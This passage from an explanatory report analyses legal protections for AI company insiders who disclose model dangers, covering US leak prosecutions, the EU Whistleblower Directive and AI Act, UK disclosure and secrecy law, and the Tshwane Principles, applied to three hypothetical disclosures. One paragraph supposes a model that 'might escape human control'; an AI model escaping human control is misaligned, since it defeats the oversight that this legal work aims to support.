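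A grand jury indicted him in January on five counts of unlawfully transmitting national defence information and one of keeping it. According to the indictment, quoted in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026), he told the reporter that he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. He pleaded not guilty. Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026) reported that in May a judge ordered his release to home confinement with electronic monitoring and no internet access. His trial was due to begin on 22 February 2027.

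During the investigation, FBI agents searched Natanson's home and seized her devices, although prosecutors have not charged her. The Post said the seizure endangered communications with more than 1,000 sources. Magistrate Judge William Porter, who had approved the search, later said nobody had told him about a federal law limiting searches for journalists' records. He stopped the FBI from examining the devices and said he would review them himself. Prosecutors were contesting that decision in May. An investigation into someone else's leak could therefore expose a careful source at an AI company.

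The FBI arrested Brinksman on 23 October 2026. He had worked for the CIA and then for one of its contractors. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced a charge of unlawfully transmitting national defence information to a romantic partner who published it. Her newsletter ran at least five articles that matched classified reports, according to the FBI affidavit described in The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026). The affidavit relies on database logs, phone records, emails and badge-swipe records.

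Prosecutors wanted to keep Brinksman in jail because of the secrets he could remember. Porter, who was also the magistrate judge in this case, ordered Brinksman's release on 27 October, and a district judge upheld the order the next day. *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that Brinksman must live with his mother, wear a GPS monitor and avoid the journalist. At the end of October, he was awaiting trial and faced up to ten years in prison.

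The duty of secrecy also continues after a person leaves the job. In April the FBI arrested a woman named Williams, who had worked for a special military unit at Fort Bragg until 2016. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that she faces four counts under section 793(d) for allegedly telling a journalist about the unit's tactics and members. An engineer who left an AI company would likewise still have to keep secret what they had read in a classified test report.

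### Proving a danger that nobody can measure

Even an insider who reports an AI risk to a lawful recipient may struggle to show that the disclosure qualifies for protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks). Most of the researchers who noticed a danger would then be government employees or contractors, and much of their evidence would probably be classified.

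Hastings-Woodhouse argues that contractors would find it hard to prove a "substantial and specific danger" from advanced AI, because experts disagree about the risks and nobody can predict when they might materialise. In the Chambers case, the court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers could point to car accidents, but a researcher who thinks a model might escape human control has no accidents to cite and may have only a few odd test results.

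Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a remedy, taken from an earlier plan for AI whistleblowing, that would protect anyone who has a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Insiders can already rely on a reasonable belief, but it must be a belief that a danger exists. Suppose a researcher estimates a 1 in 500 chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, and thinks that telling an inspector general would halve it. A judge might find a danger of 0.2% too remote to be "substantial and specific", but a reasonable belief that disclosure would reduce it to 0.1% would meet the new test.

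This test has a weakness: it sets no minimum, so an employee could argue that almost any disclosure makes a disaster slightly less likely. The problem is limited for classified information, because the recipients would still be people entitled to receive it. A false alarm would take up some of their time but reveal nothing to an enemy. Applying the same test to press disclosures would be much riskier. S. 1792 keeps the older wording.

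Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends a formal dissent process for technical staff, modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. At the commission, a three-person panel reviews safety disagreements. Its members should ideally have technical expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, employees could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present their case, and they could appeal. The panel would have to try to resolve the disagreement rather than just record it. The Office of Special Counsel has called it "untested" whether current law protects people who use dissent channels, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to add these channels to the statutes for both employees and contractors.

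For urgent dangers, the proposal would adapt CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send warnings quickly to the President and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The NSA could run the AI version. But if the whole project operated under an intelligence agency, contractors would lose the protections of sections 4712 and 4701, so changing the definition of danger in those laws would not help them. Congress would have to amend section 3234 as well.

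### The classified versions of A, B and C

The engineer in A has the clearest case for using official channels. If the fault could seriously injure people, it may well count as a substantial and specific danger. The engineer could take the agency's Secret report to an inspector general and, depending on the agency, to Congress. It is less certain that the law would forbid retaliation, because the company may have no contract with the agency. The engineer's own unclassified notes could support a separate report under California or New York law. Giving the agency's report to a newspaper could be a crime even if it led the company to fix the fault.

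The researcher in B obtained a classified sentience finding under a contract with a defence agency. Section 4701 would normally apply, but it excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. A model's suffering is not a danger to the public, so to be protected the researcher would need to report something else, such as an official classifying the result to avoid embarrassment. Classifying it for that reason would violate Executive Order 13526 and might count as an abuse of authority connected with the contract. The researcher can also challenge the classification, and the order forbids retribution for doing so. If the researcher published the result instead, a jury might doubt that it related to the national defence, but the researcher would have to stand trial before that was decided.

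The employee in C could have a protected concern if the intelligence agency has no replacement for the model and is hiding this from Congress, or if losing the model would endanger people. An inspector general or an intelligence committee could then press the agency to act before the model is retired. If the agency has planned badly for an ordinary retirement, the employee may still be able to report gross mismanagement, but minor delays would not qualify. Announcing the retirement date to help the model's other users would expose the employee to prosecution, because a foreign intelligence service would want the same information.

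## Legal protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom sometimes protects an engineer who tells a newspaper about a dangerous model, whereas American law gives almost no protection. Neither EU nor UK law lets an insider publish state secrets. EU and UK laws affect many AI staff, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Dublin.

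### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each EU member state writes into its own law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach. The directive does not protect reports of a danger that involves no breach, whereas New York's law protects reports of danger even if no rule is broken.

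The Directive covers anyone who learned of the breach through work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, trainees and suppliers' staff. It also covers former staff and job applicants. A freelancer hired to find faults in a model by attacking it is therefore protected, unlike one in California.

The insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can then report it in three ways:

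1. **Inside the company.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a confidential channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to give feedback.
2. **To an authority.** The insider can go straight to this step. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report, and must give feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay.
3. **To the public.** Article 15 allows this if the insider has reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. The insider can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

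If the engineer in test disclosure A reports the fault to an authority on 1 September and nothing happens, the engineer can go public in early December, or in March if the authority can justify taking six months. But according to the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, national laws treat public disclosure differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

A dismissed employee need only show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for the dismissal. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal.

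Under Article 21(7), a report or publication that meets the Directive's conditions is a lawful disclosure of any trade secret it contains. American trade secret immunity does not cover publication. The European insider must reasonably believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, so the engineer in A could probably publish the failed test but not the model's whole design. No contract can waive these rights, but they don't excuse a separate crime, such as hacking a manager's account to get the evidence.

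### How the AI Act comes under the Directive

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, as first planned. The updated text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change that date.

The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an employee who finds that a hiring tool does not meet those rules may have no breach to report.

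The duties most relevant to A already apply. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An employee on any team could report inadequate cybersecurity, for example. Article 2(8), reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't affect A, because the model is already in public use, but it could make a fault in an unreleased model harder to report.

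### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains.

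AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the AI Office's channel the first in the world to specialise in AI. AIWI is not neutral, because it advised on the channel's policies, and it says it cannot verify the confidentiality protections in practice. The Commission's page gives no usage figures. The Directive's rule on yearly statistics from member states covers reports to national authorities but not reports to the AI Office.

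The office invites reports about any activity that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, but the Directive protects only reports of breaches. An employee could therefore report a real danger and still have no claim after being dismissed. The insider also has to pick the right form. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the office's separate complaints tool requires a name and does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

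A report can have greater consequences in the EU than in California. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The July amendments also let the AI Office inspect companies' premises in the EU and question staff about chatbots and other systems that a developer builds on its own model.

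### Reporting to the AI Office from California

A California employee can use the tool but gets no EU protection from retaliation, which applies only to working relationships governed by EU law. An engineer who works in Dublin would normally keep Irish protection even if the contract specified California law, because under EU rules a contract's choice of law can't remove the mandatory protections of the country where someone usually works.

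American law fills little of this gap. SB 53 does not list the AI Office among its recipients, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers breaches of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not qualify. Federal trade secret immunity covers disclosures to American officials. A company could therefore sue an employee in an American court for sending its secrets to the AI Office, and Article 21(7) would not bind that court.

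AIWI points out that the employee might still qualify for SEC protection if the company misled shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure. Where SB 53 applies, the employee could also report to California's attorney general, but the company might then argue that it dismissed the employee for the report to Brussels. For most Californians, anonymity is the only real protection the tool offers.

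### Classified information in the EU

Article 3 of the Directive leaves national and EU rules on classified information unchanged, and the immunity in Article 21 is subject to that exception. France excludes national defence secrets from its whistleblower law. Germany generally excludes classified information too, but lets staff report crimes through their employer's internal channel if the information has the lowest classification level.

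An engineer who has read a classified French test result would therefore have to report it through whatever official procedures France allows. The Directive could still cover a report based on the company's own tests.

### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added the UK's main whistleblower rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. These rules protect employees, and many agency workers and contractors, if they pass two tests.

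The first test is whether the worker reasonably believes that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the concealment of any of these. A danger to one person is enough, even if it involves no lawbreaking.

The second test depends on the recipient, and becomes harder to pass outside the company:

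| Recipient | What the worker must show |
|---|---|
| **Employer** | Only that the content qualifies |
| **Regulator or other body on an official list** | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true and within that body's remit |
| **Anyone else, including a reporter** | The same belief in its truth, reasonable conduct and no motive of personal gain. The worker must also have reported the matter already, or have reason to fear retaliation or, if no listed body covers the matter, the loss of evidence |

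For exceptionally serious failures, the worker can go to an outsider without reporting first. The official list includes the data protection regulator and members of Parliament. At the end of 2025, it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body best able to understand a fault in a frontier model.

Compensation for dismissal has no upper limit, which matters to staff who hold valuable shares. But the disclosure must be the only or main reason for the dismissal, a stricter test than SB 53's.

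### The Official Secrets Act and David Shayler

The Employment Rights Act does not protect a disclosure if making it is a crime, and it excludes staff of the intelligence agencies. The Official Secrets Act 1989 criminalises many disclosures about security, intelligence, defence and international relations, with a maximum sentence of two years. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing intelligence information without authority, even if no harm results. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors usually have to prove that the disclosure was damaging.

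An AI company that lets officials test its model may not count as a contractor, because it may not be supplying a service. Section 5 of the Act could still apply to its staff if officials gave them protected information in confidence. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the disclosure was damaging and that the employee had reason to know it would be.

David Shayler worked for MI5, the domestic security service, from 1991 to 1996. He gave documents to the Mail on Sunday, some marked Top Secret. In August 1997, the newspaper published articles based on his disclosures. The House of Lords judgment *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) records his argument that he wanted to expose illegality and inefficiency that had put lives at risk. Prosecutors alleged that the newspaper had paid him a substantial sum.

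The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled in March 2002 that sections 1 and 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, under which David Shayler was charged, allowed no public-interest defence. Section 4 covers material such as intercepted communications. According to Casemine's *Shayler, R v*, the court found the ban on disclosure compatible with freedom of expression because Shayler could have taken his concerns to certain officials or asked for permission to publish, and could have asked a court to review a refusal. The Attorney General must also consent to any prosecution. A jury later convicted Shayler, and he was sentenced to six months in prison.

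The weakness of this reasoning is that an insider has to ask the government they want to criticise for permission. A court review might also take months, during which a dangerous model could remain in use.

In *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights, whose jurisdiction covers the UK and every EU country, found that Romania had violated an intelligence officer's freedom of expression by convicting him for revealing unlawful phone tapping. The Romanian courts had not properly considered the public interest in his disclosure. A European leaker can rely on that ruling, but usually only after a conviction.

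### British reform proposals

In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended adding a public-interest defence to the Official Secrets Act 1989 and creating an independent commissioner to receive concerns about official secrets. The National Security Act 2023 replaced older espionage laws but left the 1989 Act in force without the defence.

Campaigners also want an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and protect people who report wrongdoing. Members of Parliament have put forward bills to create one, but such bills rarely pass without government support. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made a narrower change, adding sexual harassment to the kinds of wrongdoing that workers can report.

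By the end of 2025, the UK Parliament had not passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI staff. The government had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had still not published a bill. Such rules would help employees even without a whistleblowing provision, because staff could report breaches of them.

### The laws applied to A, B and C

| Test disclosure | European Union | United Kingdom | Main difference from US law |
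|---|---|---|---|
| **A, ordinary** | Protected if the fault breaches the AI Act or another covered EU law | Protected if the fault endangers someone or breaches a legal duty | Protection can extend to the press |
| **A, classified** | National law decides | The agency's report can go only to authorised officials | British insiders have no general right to take it to legislators |
| **B, ordinary** | Only if the company broke a covered EU law | Only if the finding also reveals lawbreaking or danger to people | Little difference |
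| **B, classified** | National law decides | Probably a crime to publish if damaging | British prosecutors would have to prove damage |
| **C, ordinary** | Only if the withdrawal breaches a covered EU law | Only if the withdrawal endangers people or breaches a legal duty | British law may protect a direct warning to a customer |
| **C, classified** | National law decides | Probably a crime to publish, because it would expose a gap in intelligence | British insiders have no general right to take it to legislators |

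If a hospital relies on the model in C for urgent care, an employee in London who warned the hospital directly could be protected, provided they had already told a manager and acted reasonably. The EU Directive probably would not protect such a private warning, because it is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, and because retiring a model may not breach any EU rule.

The researcher in B has no better protection in Europe than in the United States. The Directive covers breaches of EU animal welfare law, but the EU has no comparable rules for AI models. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so it would not help in the classified version of B.

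### The Tshwane Principles

The main proposed standard for disclosing state secrets in the public interest is the *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), known as the Tshwane Principles. They are not law, but a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has supported them and asked member states to take them into account.

The Principles would protect public employees and contractors who disclose evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not it is classified. Wrongdoing includes crimes, abuse of office, dangers to public health and safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these. Insiders could go directly to an independent oversight body with full access to secret files. To go public, they would have to meet three conditions:

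1. They have already reported the matter without an adequate response, had no suitable body to tell, reasonably feared retaliation or the loss of evidence, or faced a serious and imminent danger to people or the environment.
2. They disclose only as much as is reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing.
3. They reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

Insiders who met these conditions could not face prosecution. Those who did not meet them could still argue in court that the public interest justified the disclosure.

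Critics object that this asks courts to second-guess security judgements. A judge may not know that an apparently harmless detail would identify a source or lead an ally to stop sharing intelligence. The court would rule only after publication, so it could not undo a mistake. The third condition adds to the problem because it protects an insider whose belief was reasonable even if the disclosure did great damage.

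Courts already examine security claims. American judges can inspect classified records in freedom of information cases, and in *Shayler* the House of Lords relied on judges' ability to review a refusal of permission to disclose. If judges can weigh secrecy against the public interest before publication, lack of expertise is a poor reason to stop them from doing so afterwards. The risk of irreversible harm is a better objection. It supports requiring insiders to go first to an independent body that can see the files and act quickly, unless lives are in immediate danger.

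With that change, the Principles would still help the engineer in the classified version of A, who could warn the public if the fault threatened lives and officials failed to act. But they cover public employees and contractors, so they might not protect staff at a company that only volunteered its model for government testing.
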